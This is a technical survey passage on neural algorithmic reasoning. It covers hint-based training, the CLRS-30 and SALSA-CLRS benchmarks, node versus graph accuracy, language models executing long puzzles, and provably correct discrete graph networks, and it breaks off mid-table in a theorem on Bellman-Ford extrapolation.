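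During training, each step can start from the true state (teacher forcing) or from the network's own prediction (free running). In the earlier Bellman-Ford example, the true estimates for s, a, b and c after round 2 are 0, 3, 1 and 5. Suppose the network outputs 2.6 for a, a squared error of 0.16, and gets the others right. With teacher forcing, round 3 starts from the true value of 3, so c correctly becomes 3 + 1 = 4. In free running, round 3 starts from 2.6, so c becomes 3.6. Bellman-Ford always keeps the smaller estimate, so later rounds don't correct the 2.6 or the 3.6.

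At test time the network has to continue from its own previous states, but teacher forcing does not train it on the states that its own errors produce. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use teacher forcing anyway, because their network replaces its state after every step with one from a fixed finite set, which removes small errors. Like earlier work, they also run the network for exactly as many steps as the true trace has. Such a test does not show whether the network would stop at the right time.

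Training with hints does not always improve accuracy. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) tested graph attention networks, which weight each neighbour's message by a learned score, on larger graphs than those in training. Average accuracy on breadth-first search was 98.74% without hints and 94.82% with them. On Bellman-Ford it was 90.14% without hints and 86.59% with them. The averages with hints include some runs with different settings. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) also found no consistent gain from hints.

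The networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova are an exception: they had perfect test scores when trained with hints, but without hints they never reached a perfect validation score, even on breadth-first search. Hints may be most useful when a network can represent the algorithm's states exactly. They also matter for verification. A network trained without them has no decoder for its intermediate states, so anyone who wants to prove that each step is correct must first find a mapping from those states to the algorithm's.

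### Early neural program learners

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced the Neural Turing Machine in 2014. It connects a neural network to a memory that the network reads and writes through differentiable operations, so ordinary training can adjust how the network uses the memory. The researchers trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 items. It copied sequences of 50 items with few mistakes, but at 120 it wrote one item twice, which shifted every later item by one place.

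Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU (2015) applied the same small update repeatedly to a grid of numbers. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, it added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error in their tests. A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever reported in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* that a version with near-perfect scores on 100-digit decimal multiplication could compute 2 × 2 but failed when both 2s had many leading zeros, a pattern that almost never occurs in random test numbers.

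The Neural Programmer-Interpreter of Reed and de Freitas (2015) learned which subprogram to call at each step from full execution traces, an early form of hints. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, found that the model generalised poorly to longer inputs. They changed the traces so that programs called themselves on smaller pieces of the problem. Each call then had to handle only a small set of situations, so they could check them all and prove that the learned programs were correct on inputs of any length.

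### Matching the network to the algorithm

A network's architecture also affects which procedures it learns easily. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) call a good match between architecture and procedure algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network would compute the target if each of its n modules were replaced by a certain function. The network aligns well if every module can learn its function from few examples, as measured by n times the number of examples needed for the hardest function. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that a well-aligned network needs fewer examples to learn the whole task, but the proof assumes that the modules learn one after another and covers only inputs from the training distribution.

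Bellman-Ford shows why this matters. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, use a graph network whose layers compute

h(v) ← f_up( h(v), min over neighbours u of f_msg(h(u), w(u,v)) ).

The minimum over neighbours is built in, so f_msg only has to learn to add its two inputs, and f_up to return the smaller of its two inputs.

A network that takes a mean has a harder task. In round 3 of the example, node c has three candidate distances: its own 5, 4 through a, and 6 through b. The minimum is 4 and the mean is 5. If c had a candidate of 9 through another neighbour, the minimum would still be 4 but the mean would rise to 6. The network would have to learn messages whose average lets it recover the smallest candidate, and messages that work for three neighbours may not work for thirty.

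He, Jenne and colleagues trained a two-layer network that takes minimums on a few graphs with at most six nodes. The network had 18,240 connections between neurons. They tried four methods for finding the important ones, and three identified the ten parameters that Bellman-Ford needs in theory.

### CLRS-30 and SALSA-CLRS

Most published scores come from CLRS-30, a 2022 benchmark of thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including sorting, string matching, geometry and graph algorithms. It represents every problem as a graph and supplies inputs, hints and outputs. Networks normally train on at most 16 items and are tested on 64.

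*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) lists G-ForgetNet (2024) as the strongest earlier model, with an average of 82.89% over the thirty tasks. The FloydNet model averaged 96.64%. It keeps a state for every ordered pair of items and updates the state of (i, k) from those of (i, j) and (j, k) for every middle item j. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds shortest distances between all pairs of nodes in much the same way, so this is another case of alignment. The computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of items.

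*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the best scores of late 2026. A network of similar shape, trained without hints, averaged 97.04% with a separate copy for each task and 97.20% with one copy for all thirty. FloydNet's average includes ten tasks trained with hints; without hints, it is 94.81%. Mohsenvand also reports 97.98% from choosing between two versions of the network for each task, but made some of those choices after seeing results. With the originally registered choices, the average is 94.77%.

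Scores this high don't show how the network would do on harder inputs, partly because the official test graphs are shallow. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova describe them as random graphs of 64 nodes in which each possible edge is present with probability 0.5. Two given nodes in such a graph have no common neighbour with probability 0.75^62, about two in a hundred million, so breadth-first search almost always finishes within two rounds. For Bellman-Ford, Mohsenvand found that the official answers are only 4 to 7 hops deep.

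To test greater depth, Mohsenvand ran Bellman-Ford networks on a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the source. For each town, the networks had to identify the previous town on the shortest route from the source. Three copies of the general network, the version behind the 97.04% average, got 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 right. All their errors were on towns at least 27 roads from the source, and no training graph went deeper than 15. The other version carries no continuous state between steps and adds up route lengths by a fixed rule that Mohsenvand wrote. All three copies of it got all 250 right.

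SALSA-CLRS, a benchmark by Minder and colleagues, varies the size and type of graph. It covers six graph algorithms, with models trained on random graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. The test graphs come from three families: Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every possible edge is equally likely; Watts–Strogatz graphs, which have mostly local connections and some long-range links; and Delaunay graphs, which can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing edges.

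One of its baselines is a pointer graph network, a graph neural network built for algorithmic tasks. After training on small Erdős–Rényi graphs, it labelled 98.9% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on Erdős–Rényi graphs of 1,600 nodes. Its accuracy fell to 80.6% on Watts–Strogatz graphs of the same size and 40.3% on Delaunay graphs. Much of the drop in accuracy is probably due to search depth, since paths in large planar graphs, such as Delaunay graphs, tend to be much longer than in random ones.

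### Correct nodes and correct graphs

All these scores count nodes or similar small parts of an answer. Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, object that one wrong label can ruin a whole solution. In a shortest-path tree, for example, each node points to the previous node on its route, so one wrong pointer near the source may break every route that passes through it.

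Graph accuracy is the share of graphs for which every node is correct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report node accuracy and graph accuracy for a pointer graph network on breadth-first search. The table also shows the average number of wrong nodes per graph and the graph accuracy expected if errors at different nodes were independent.

| Nodes | Node accuracy | Wrong nodes per graph | Graph accuracy if errors were independent | Measured graph accuracy |
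|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99.8% | 0.16 | 85% | 88.1% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 0.64 | 53% | 66.3% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 10.4 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 24 | below 0.00000001% | 0.0% |

In a graph of 1,600 nodes, 1.5% is 24 nodes, so a graph without any error would be rare. The measured figures at the smaller sizes are a little higher than they would be if errors were independent, which suggests that errors cluster in certain graphs or training runs.

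Schutz and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate graph accuracy for models whose code was unavailable. G-ForgetNet labels 95.19% of nodes correctly on Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges that connects a graph. At that rate, it would label every node correctly in about 4.3% of 64-node graphs. Their own method, which learns to choose one node at a time, scored 59.0% on this task and 93.6% on Bellman-Ford. But for these two tasks they stopped each run as soon as it reached a correct solution, so the network did not have to detect when it had finished.

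The right measure depends on how the output is used. If a program needs the whole tree to be correct, getting 98.5% of nodes right is a failure, but a system that uses the output as a rough guide might tolerate 24 errors. A network guaranteed to give the correct output for every input would score 100% on both measures.

### What a run of correct answers proves

A perfect test score still supports only a limited statistical claim. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

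p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a network passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred correct answers give an upper bound of 3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million correct answers.

The tests have to be independent. The official Bellman-Ford test in CLRS-30 has 2,048 answers, one for each node of 32 graphs. Nodes in the same graph share its edges and the network's earlier mistakes, so there are only 32 independent tests. A network that gets all 2,048 answers right could still fail on up to about 9% of such graphs.

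The bound also holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. Three million correct answers on Erdős–Rényi graphs would give no bound for Delaunay graphs, and random multiplication problems would hardly ever have exposed the Neural GPU's trouble with leading zeros. Users often choose inputs for a reason, and attackers certainly do, so the inputs that matter may be ones the test distribution almost never produces.

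Targeted tests find such failures faster than random ones. When Mohsenvand changed the numbers in test inputs in ways that should leave every answer the same, the general network changed up to 636 of its 2,048 Bellman-Ford answers. In another experiment, networks had to find strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges. Mohsenvand altered small graphs one edge at a time and kept those on which several trained networks disagreed. Adding these graphs to the training data raised the official score from 90.02% to 97.12%. This method misses errors when the networks agree on a wrong answer, and disagreements on 16-node graphs almost never revealed the errors that remained on 64-node graphs.

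A position paper by He, Nerem and colleagues, who proposed the working definition of the field, recommends that benchmarks include separate tests for graph structure, the number of reasoning steps and how the input is written. Such tests would show much more clearly where a network fails, but each would still sample from a distribution that someone chose.

### The taught procedure and the learned one

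Even training on hints does not ensure that a network follows the taught procedure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard CLRS-30 network on insertion sort, which inserts one value at a time into its place in a growing sorted list. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely changed.

They then applied the network's output decoder to its hidden states before the run had finished. The decoder already gave the fully sorted order for 32 of 64 test lists at step 4, and for 52 by step 10. Insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14. The network had evidently learned a faster way to order 16 numbers, one that relies on every item being able to exchange messages with every other. A proof that followed insertion sort step by step would therefore fail for this network, even if its answers were right.

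Saldyt and Kambhampati compared trained networks with compiled ones, whose weights they had set analytically to execute the algorithm. They trained at least 128 networks per algorithm so that one unlucky run could not determine the result. Even the networks trained on traces of the algorithm's steps predicted those traces well only in the early steps. The learned attention, which determines the neighbours a node draws on, slightly resembled the compiled networks' attention at first and then diverged. Across networks, accuracy on the task was not strongly related to how well a network predicted the traces or how closely its attention matched the compiled version.

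Different attention does not prove that the algorithm is different, since a network could compute the same states in another way. For Bellman-Ford, though, the design of the standard network that Saldyt and Kambhampati examined gives a more specific reason to suspect another procedure. Edge lengths affect how strongly a node attends to each neighbour but never enter the values it receives, so the network has no natural place to add d(u) and w(u,v) during a step. They found that the decoder does a surprising amount of the computing, and suggest that the network may leave some of the work with edge lengths to the decoder.

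A network trained on two tasks can also use its results for one as a shortcut to the other. He, Jenne and colleagues trained a single network on both Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search and found that it based its breadth-first search answers on the shortest-path distances. This can give correct outputs, because a node with a finite distance is reachable. But errors in the distances may then cause errors in the reachability answers, which would not happen if the network ran a separate search.

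Some algorithms are much harder to learn than others. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before backing up, so each step depends on the one before. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks scored about 99% on it for graphs of the sizes used in training, but 11.82% on larger graphs. Longer traces were not the cause, since breadth-first search still scored 92.90% when the researchers rewrote its traces to expand one neighbour at a time. The more complicated hints were not the cause either, since depth-first search still scored 11.66% with simpler ones.

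Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent best learns algorithms that many processors could finish quickly in parallel. Other results suggest that this describes common architectures better than training in general. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete networks learned depth-first search perfectly with hints. Mohsenvand's version without a continuous state learned it without hints and was correct on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. It needed as many steps as the graph had nodes, so the algorithm remained sequential.

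Agreement between a network's states and an algorithm's is weaker evidence than it may look. Yu and colleagues found that FloydNet's layers followed the intermediate answers of Kadane's algorithm, which scans a list once to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. They say this is consistent with a learned state update but does not establish faithful execution. Agreement on tested inputs is a test score for step correctness, so the 3/n bound applies to it too.

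### Language models that execute step by step

A large language model can execute an algorithm by writing out each intermediate state and reading it back before writing the next. In 2025 researchers disagreed about how long models could continue doing this. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of n disks must be moved to another peg one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. The models' accuracy fell to zero as disks were added, even when the prompt contained the algorithm.

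Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had hit output length limits. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and models that could not list them all could write a short program to do so. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models could not solve the puzzle, but a model that writes a program leaves the execution to the computer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the puzzle in stages, and they still failed at around eight disks. That takes only 255 moves, so output limits were not the whole explanation.

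Small error rates per move explain much of the failure on long puzzles. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes the 255 moves for eight disks without error only 8% of the time. At 0.999, it succeeds 77% of the time with eight disks, but only 36% of the time with ten disks, which require 1,023 moves.

Errors are not independent in practice. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the necessary facts, and asked them only to keep a running total. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, much as a network trained with teacher forcing can go wrong in free running. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

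*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (November 2025), describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system makes a separate request for each move, shows the model only the current state and the strategy, and samples answers until one leads the others by a set number of votes. Language models can therefore get past the collapse at about ten disks when an outside program divides up the work and filters errors. Anyone can check such a solution move by move, but one correct run does not guarantee that the next will be correct.

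In a result from November 2026, Mohsenvand similarly divided the work between a language model and a small trained network. The task was to read up to 1,000 statements about who is whose parent and decide whether one person was another's ancestor. An open language model with 7 billion parameters, working alone, was right only 44% of the time at 1,000 statements. Mohsenvand then kept the model's weights fixed and used it only to read the statements, while the small network chained them together. After training on questions with at most 16 statements each, this combination answered every test question correctly at 1,000 statements in each of six training runs.

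## Discrete states and exhaustive checking

No test set can contain every graph, because there are infinitely many. But a designer can build a network in which only finitely many cases can arise at one node in one step. A verifier can then check each case and extend the result to graphs of any size by induction over the steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova designed their discrete networks to allow this kind of proof.

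One design restricts an attention-based graph network in three ways. Every node and edge must be in one of a few fixed states. Each attention head delivers exactly one message to each node. The network processes numbers such as edge lengths in a separate channel, where they can influence which message a node receives but not what the message contains.

### One step of the network

Let x(i) be the state of node i and e(j→i) the state of the edge from j to i. An undirected edge counts as two edges, one in each direction, and every node also has an edge to itself. Learned matrices turn the sender's state into two vectors, Q(j) and V(j), the receiver's state into K(i), and the edge's state into K(j→i). The score of the edge is

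a(j→i) = Q(j) · (K(i) + K(j→i)) / √h,

where h is the length of the vectors. The scores of all the edges into node i determine how much each sender contributes to the message m(i):

p(j→i) = exp(a(j→i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(a(k→i)/τ)

m(i) = Σ_k p(k→i) · V(k)

At a high temperature τ, several senders contribute to the message m(i). As τ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the edge with the highest score. Training starts with τ at 3.0 and lowers it to 0.01, because an all-or-nothing choice from the start would give the optimiser no gradient to follow. At run time the network uses hard attention, which selects only the edge with the highest score, so m(i) is the vector V(k) of a single sender.

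Two small networks, F and G, then update the states:

x(i) ← Discretize( F( x(i), m(i) ) )

e(j→i) ← Discretize( G( e(j→i), p(i→j)·V(i), p(j→i)·V(j) ) )

Discretize computes one score for each allowed state and selects the state with the highest score. The result is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the chosen state and 0 everywhere else. A node carries only this vector and the numbers in the separate channel into the next step.

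With ordinary attention, the message would depend on the size of the graph. If a visited neighbour scores 5 points more than each unvisited one, it gets e^5, or about 148, times as much weight. It then contributes 148/158, or 94%, of the message when there are ten unvisited neighbours, but only 13% when there are a thousand. With hard attention, it contributes the whole message in both cases.

### Numbers in a separate channel

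A short list of states cannot represent arbitrary edge lengths or the indices of nodes in a graph of unlimited size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova call these numbers scalars. Scalars affect the attention block only through one extra bit in each edge's key, which marks the edge with the best (smallest or largest) scalar. Attention is meant to select edges by state first and use the bit only to break ties. This works only if the bit marks the best edge among those in the same state. If it marked the best of all the edges into a node, that edge might come from an unvisited neighbour, and nothing would distinguish two visited neighbours.

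In the first version of the method (2024), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova added the scalar to the score. If visited neighbours scored 10 points above unvisited ones, an unvisited neighbour whose scalar was 11 higher would still score higher. They argued that training could push the scores of different states far enough apart to prevent this, but that works only if the scalars stay within a known range. Replacing the scalar with a single bit removed that condition.

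Many algorithms also have to change their numbers. The 2025 version does so with three switches:

s(i) ← inc(x(i)) + keep(x(i))·s(i) + Σ_j push(e(j→i))·s(j→i)

s(i→j) ← inc(e(i→j)) + keep(e(i→j))·s(i→j) + push(x(i))·s(i)

Here s(i) is the scalar of node i, and s(i→j) is the scalar of the edge from i to j. Each switch is 0 or 1 and depends only on the new state of the node or edge. The network learns when to add one to a scalar, keep it or push it to a neighbouring node or edge, and ordinary arithmetic computes the new values.

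Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest distances by settling the closest remaining node at each step, shows how this works. In the four-node example from earlier, the edge s–b has length 1 and pushes this number to b as its distance. Node b then pushes its distance to the edge that leads to a. Adding that edge's own length of 2 makes its scalar 3, the length of the path from s through b to a. The direct edge from s to a still has 4, so the next step selects the route through b.

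Rodionov and Prokhorenkova chose an approach in which the network never has to learn addition, because Klindt found in 2023 that some networks trained to add real numbers do not learn the exact rule.

### Checking breadth-first search

In the benchmark's version of breadth-first search, every node must also point to its parent, the neighbour from which the search first reached it. If several neighbours qualify, the parent is the one with the lowest index. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use two node states, which can be called Visited and Unvisited, and two edge states, Pointer and Empty. Suppose at the start the source is Visited and points to itself, while all other nodes are Unvisited and all other edges are Empty.

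A node's new state depends only on its old state and on the state of the node whose message it receives. This gives four cases:

| Node's state | Sender's state | Required new state |
|---|---|---|
| Unvisited | Unvisited | Unvisited |
| Unvisited | Visited | Visited |
| Visited | Unvisited | Visited |
| Visited | Visited | Visited |

The verifier runs the trained update network on each case and compares the result with the table. With k node states and h attention heads, there are at most k^(h+1) cases, so five states and two heads give at most 125.

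The attention block needs separate tests, because the table is useful only if the right message arrives. For an Unvisited receiver, an edge from a Visited neighbour must score higher than one from an Unvisited neighbour. The tie-breaking bit must also raise the score for every pair of states. These conditions ensure that an Unvisited node receives the message from its lowest-index Visited neighbour, if it has one.

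A Visited node receives a message in every round too, and this must not give it a second parent. One way to prevent this is for its Pointer edge to score higher than all its Empty edges, so that the message always comes from its existing parent. The edge rule is then that an Empty edge becomes a Pointer if it has just carried a message from a Visited node, and all other edges stay as they are. The verifier can check this rule by listing cases as well.

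The induction goes as follows. Assume that after t rounds, the Visited nodes are exactly those within t hops of the source, and that each of them has the right parent. This holds at t = 0. In the next round:

1. A Visited node stays Visited and keeps its parent.
2. An Unvisited node at t + 1 hops has at least one Visited neighbour. All its Visited neighbours are exactly t hops from the source, since a closer one would put the node itself closer. It hears from the one with the lowest index, becomes Visited and points to it.
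3. A node farther away has no Visited neighbour, so it hears from an Unvisited node and stays Unvisited.

The assumption therefore holds after t + 1 rounds. The argument does not depend on the size of the graph, because a node receives one message whether it has three neighbours or three thousand.

This proves that each step is correct, as well as the output. The designer names the states before training, so nobody can choose a convenient mapping afterwards. The proof also establishes a limited kind of internal correspondence. If someone changes a node from Unvisited to Visited between two rounds, its neighbours update as they would in the algorithm, because the table and the attention tests cover that case too.

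### Results on larger graphs

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their networks on SALSA-CLRS graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested them on sparse graphs with up to 1,600. Training each network for 1,000 steps, with 32 graphs per step, took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The discrete networks scored 100% on all six tasks at every size, averaged over five training runs. The table compares them at 1,600 nodes with the pointer graph network, a SALSA-CLRS baseline.

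| Task | Pointer graph network, nodes correct | Pointer graph network, graphs correct | Discrete network, graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Prim (cheapest connecting edges) | 66.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Eccentricity | | 83.0% | 100% |

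A maximal independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them, to which no other node can be added without introducing an edge. Eccentricity is the distance from the source to the farthest node, a single number for each graph. One processor trained on all six tasks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, also scored 100% throughout. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed only the discretisation, the networks did no better than the baselines.

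They then checked the state transitions and attention blocks of their trained networks and found them correct. For a network that passes such a check, the perfect test scores are useful mainly as a safeguard against mistakes in the check.

Removing the hidden vector that ordinary networks carry from step to step is not enough. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed it from their breadth-first search network, and all 23 training runs then solved the deep, dense graphs on which six of the 23 original networks had failed. On random graphs with 800 nodes, however, the new networks found the right parent for only 69% of nodes on average. They still read each node's number of neighbours as a continuous input, which lowered accuracy on large graphs. This number also has no upper limit, so a check of finitely many cases cannot cover it.

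### Recursive programs

Cai, Shin and Song had used exhaustive checking earlier, in 2017, on recursive programs they taught the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. At each step, the interpreter's recurrent network receives only a small part of a workspace as input, such as the digits under four pointers. The network carries a hidden vector of continuous numbers from step to step, but this vector resets to zero whenever a subprogram starts.

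In the original addition program, a single call works through all the columns, so the hidden vector may depend on everything since the first digit. In the recursive version, the program adds one column, moves the pointers left and calls itself. The new call starts with a zero vector and reads only a short sequence of observations. Since there are finitely many such sequences, the hidden vector can take only finitely many values, even though it is continuous in principle.

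Resetting also repaired five of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's six failing networks. Every four steps, the reset zeroed the hidden vector but kept the record of which nodes the search had reached.

The statement that Cai and colleagues have to prove for each task is

for every i in V, M(i) = P(i),

where i is a sequence of observations within one call, V the set of all such sequences that valid inputs can produce, M(i) the network's next action and P(i) the correct program's. The sequences cover the base cases, in which the program finishes without calling itself, and the reduction rules, which turn a problem into a smaller one. If the network handles all of these correctly, induction shows that it handles every valid input. Cai and colleagues call a collection of inputs that produces every sequence in V a verification set.

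They did this for four tasks, including topological sort, which orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward.

| Task | Training examples | Without recursion | With recursion | Verification set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 sums, up to 3 digits | Correct up to 5,000 digits | Correct up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort (modified) | 3 arrays of 6 or 7 items | 6.7% at 8 items, 0% at 9 | 100% up to 70 items | 1 array of 10 items |
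| Topological sort | 6 graphs of 5 or 7 nodes | Correct up to 120 nodes | Correct up to 120 nodes | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 arrays of 5 items | 73.3% at 11 items, 0% at 70 | 100% up to 70 items | 1 array of 10 items |

Both versions got every test right on addition and topological sort, but only the recursive version could be proved correct. Cai and colleagues tested sorting on 30 random arrays at each length. Even if all 30 answers at a given length were correct, the failure rate at that length could still be as high as about 10% by the 3/n rule.

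How easily a network can be verified depends heavily on which inputs its designer gives it. One array can be enough to verify a sorting program because the network receives only which of two items is larger and whether the pointers have reached certain positions. Sorting ten items produces every possible sequence of these inputs. The original bubble sort network received the digits themselves, which created so many more cases that Cai and colleagues changed its inputs. An early version of their quicksort performed just as well in tests, but its extra functions and inputs made the cases too hard to work out.

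The weak point of this method is the set V, because a single missing sequence would invalidate the proof. Cai and colleagues had to reason about every subprogram to determine which sequences could occur. They also assumed that the two numbers being added have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, though they state that both assumptions can be removed. With the discrete graph networks, a verifier can list every combination of states, including those that never occur. The verifier doesn't need to work out which combinations can occur unless the network gets one wrong.

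Neither method works directly on raw data. Cai and colleagues note that for images of handwritten digits, the number of cases could be enormous or even infinite.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof for the discrete networks covers the transition rule but not the stopping rule. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova took the number of steps from a run of the original algorithm. Breadth-first search could instead always run for n − 1 rounds on a graph with n nodes, which is enough for any such graph, because extra rounds change nothing. For other algorithms, the designer could add a state that means "finished". Rodionov and Prokhorenkova mention this option and consider it trivial to train, but left it out for simplicity.

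They also verified the state transitions by hand and published test code with their models, but they argued only informally from local cases to whole graphs. There are few enough local cases for a program to check them all, and the induction is short enough for a proof assistant. Each trained network needs its own check, because two training runs can produce different weights and therefore different tables.

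Rounding errors are unlikely to affect the table of states, because the verifier runs the actual network on each case and observes its output. They are a greater risk for the scalars, such as path lengths, which can take values that nobody has tested. The proof assumes that the computer adds and compares these values exactly.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that training was robust to changes in the settings, but they cannot guarantee that it will produce a correct network from every starting point. This is a minor problem for someone who needs only one correct network, because they can discard a network that fails the check and train another.

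More seriously, the restrictions rule out some computations. With hard attention, for example, a node cannot compute the mean of its neighbours' values in a single step. The network cannot carry out some steps of CLRS-30 algorithms in one application of the processor. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also had to rewrite the hints for depth-first search, because the originals included information about the graph as a whole.

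Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a discrete network for insertion sort after finding that the standard network took a shortcut. Their network arranges the numbers in a chain and gives each position one of six states, such as "left item of the current comparison". It receives the result of each comparison as a bit, so it does not have to learn to compare numbers. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 or 128 numbers.

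This worked only with an extra training signal indicating whether the current insertion had finished. Without it, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16, although it still trained on the correct states and numbers at every step. Discrete states make a correct rule easier to verify, but they do not ensure that training finds one.

The perfect scores for insertion sort are also only test results. The network has a virtual node that uses ordinary attention to mix information from every edge in the chain. The proportions of the mixture change with the length of the list, so there are infinitely many possible situations. Replacing ordinary attention with hard attention would be a natural way to make an exhaustive check possible, if the network could still learn the task.

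### Learning without hints

A verifier would ideally not need hints, since a new problem may have no known algorithm to supply them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova varied the size of the training graphs, the number of states, the temperature schedule and the length of training, but without hints the discrete networks never reached a perfect validation score, even on breadth-first search.

They then examined how the best networks used their states. A network with k node states tended to use them as distance labels, one for each layer of nodes around the source. Most of the correct parents were within the first k layers, and beyond that the updates no longer resembled breadth-first search. With enough labels, such a network might get every shallow graph right, but it would fail on any graph with more layers than it has labels.

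More states can therefore make the general rule harder to find. With two node states and one message per node, there are only 2^4 = 16 possible node-update tables, and varied small graphs can rule out those that give wrong answers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova state that with two node states and two edge states, a perfect score on sufficiently diverse validation graphs implies correctness on graphs of every size. They recommend looking for a network that scores perfectly with as few states as possible.

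The training procedure is part of the difficulty. Without hints, the network has to run every step before it receives any feedback, and an early wrong choice of state affects every later step. Even with hints, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found this kind of training more fragile than teacher forcing. They had to use graphs of at most eight nodes and, for long runs such as depth-first search, adjust the loss so that the network learned the early steps first.

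Hints are not always necessary for learning algorithms. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks without them, and Mohsenvand's network without a continuous state later learned even depth-first search without hints.

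## Low training loss as a certificate of correctness

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete networks use fixed arithmetic for addition. A network that also learns Bellman-Ford's additions works with real numbers, so no verifier can check every possible distance and edge length. A finite check can still be enough if the network's design allows only a narrow family of functions. For example, if a function is known to be a straight line, its values at two points determine it everywhere.

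*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks that take minimums over neighbours. It proves that any such network with low enough loss on a particular set of small graphs approximates Bellman-Ford on graphs of every size. A perfect test score would not guarantee this. The proof uses only the final weights, so the result holds however the optimiser found them.

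### Five parameters and eight graphs

The simplest network in the paper performs one round of Bellman-Ford. With the parameters renamed to avoid a clash with the edge lengths w(u,v), its update is

h(v) = σ( c · min over u of σ( p·d(u) + q·w(u,v) + b₁ ) + b₂ ),

where σ(z) = max(0, z) and the minimum runs over v's neighbours and v itself, at length 0. The five parameters are p, q, b₁, c and b₂. If c is positive and σ never cuts off a negative number, each candidate contributes

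cp·d(u) + cq·w(u,v) + (c·b₁ + b₂),

so the network performs the Bellman-Ford update exactly when cp = 1, cq = 1 and c·b₁ + b₂ = 0. Many settings of the five parameters meet these conditions.

Unreached nodes start at a large value β that stands in for infinity. The theorem covers every graph whose edge lengths add up to less than β.

Four of the eight training graphs consist of a single edge, with length a = 2, 4, 6 or 8. The source starts at 0 and the other node at β, and after one round the other node should hold a. The remaining four graphs are paths with two edges, where the first edge has length a = 10, 12, 14 or 16 and the second has length 0. These graphs start after one round has already taken place, so the middle node holds a and the last node holds β. After the next round, the last node should also hold a.

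In a single-edge graph, the second node chooses between its own candidate, pβ + b₁, and the source's, qa + b₁. Its own candidate does not depend on a. If the network selected it in several of the four graphs, it would give the same output in each, and that output could be right only once. In at least three graphs, therefore, the network selects the source's candidate. At most one of these can have qa + b₁ cut off at zero, because the output would then be b₂ whatever the length. At least two graphs with different lengths remain, and in both

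cq·a + (c·b₁ + b₂) = a.

A line through two such points has slope 1 and offset 0, so cq = 1 and c·b₁ + b₂ = 0. The same argument applied to the two-edge paths gives cp = 1, because a reaches the last node as a neighbour's value instead of an edge length. c cannot be negative, because the minimum would then always select the candidate with β.

The source node rules out one more fault. With p = q = c = 1, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1, the network outputs the correct value or 1, whichever is larger. It gets all eight lengths right but gives the source a distance of 1 instead of 0.

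Trained weights only come close to these conditions, so the theorem allows for error. Let ε be between 0 and 1, and let y(v) be the exact Bellman-Ford result at node v. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of the eight graphs, then at every node of every graph

(1 − ε)·y(v) − ε ≤ h(v) ≤ (1 + ε)·y(v) + ε.

The factor of 20 comes mainly from the offset. The proof has to extend a line from lengths as large as 8 back to 0, which magnifies a small error at the measured points. The table shows three settings.

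| Setting | p, q, b₁, c, b₂ | cp | cq | c·b₁ + b₂ | Largest error, one edge | Largest error, two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
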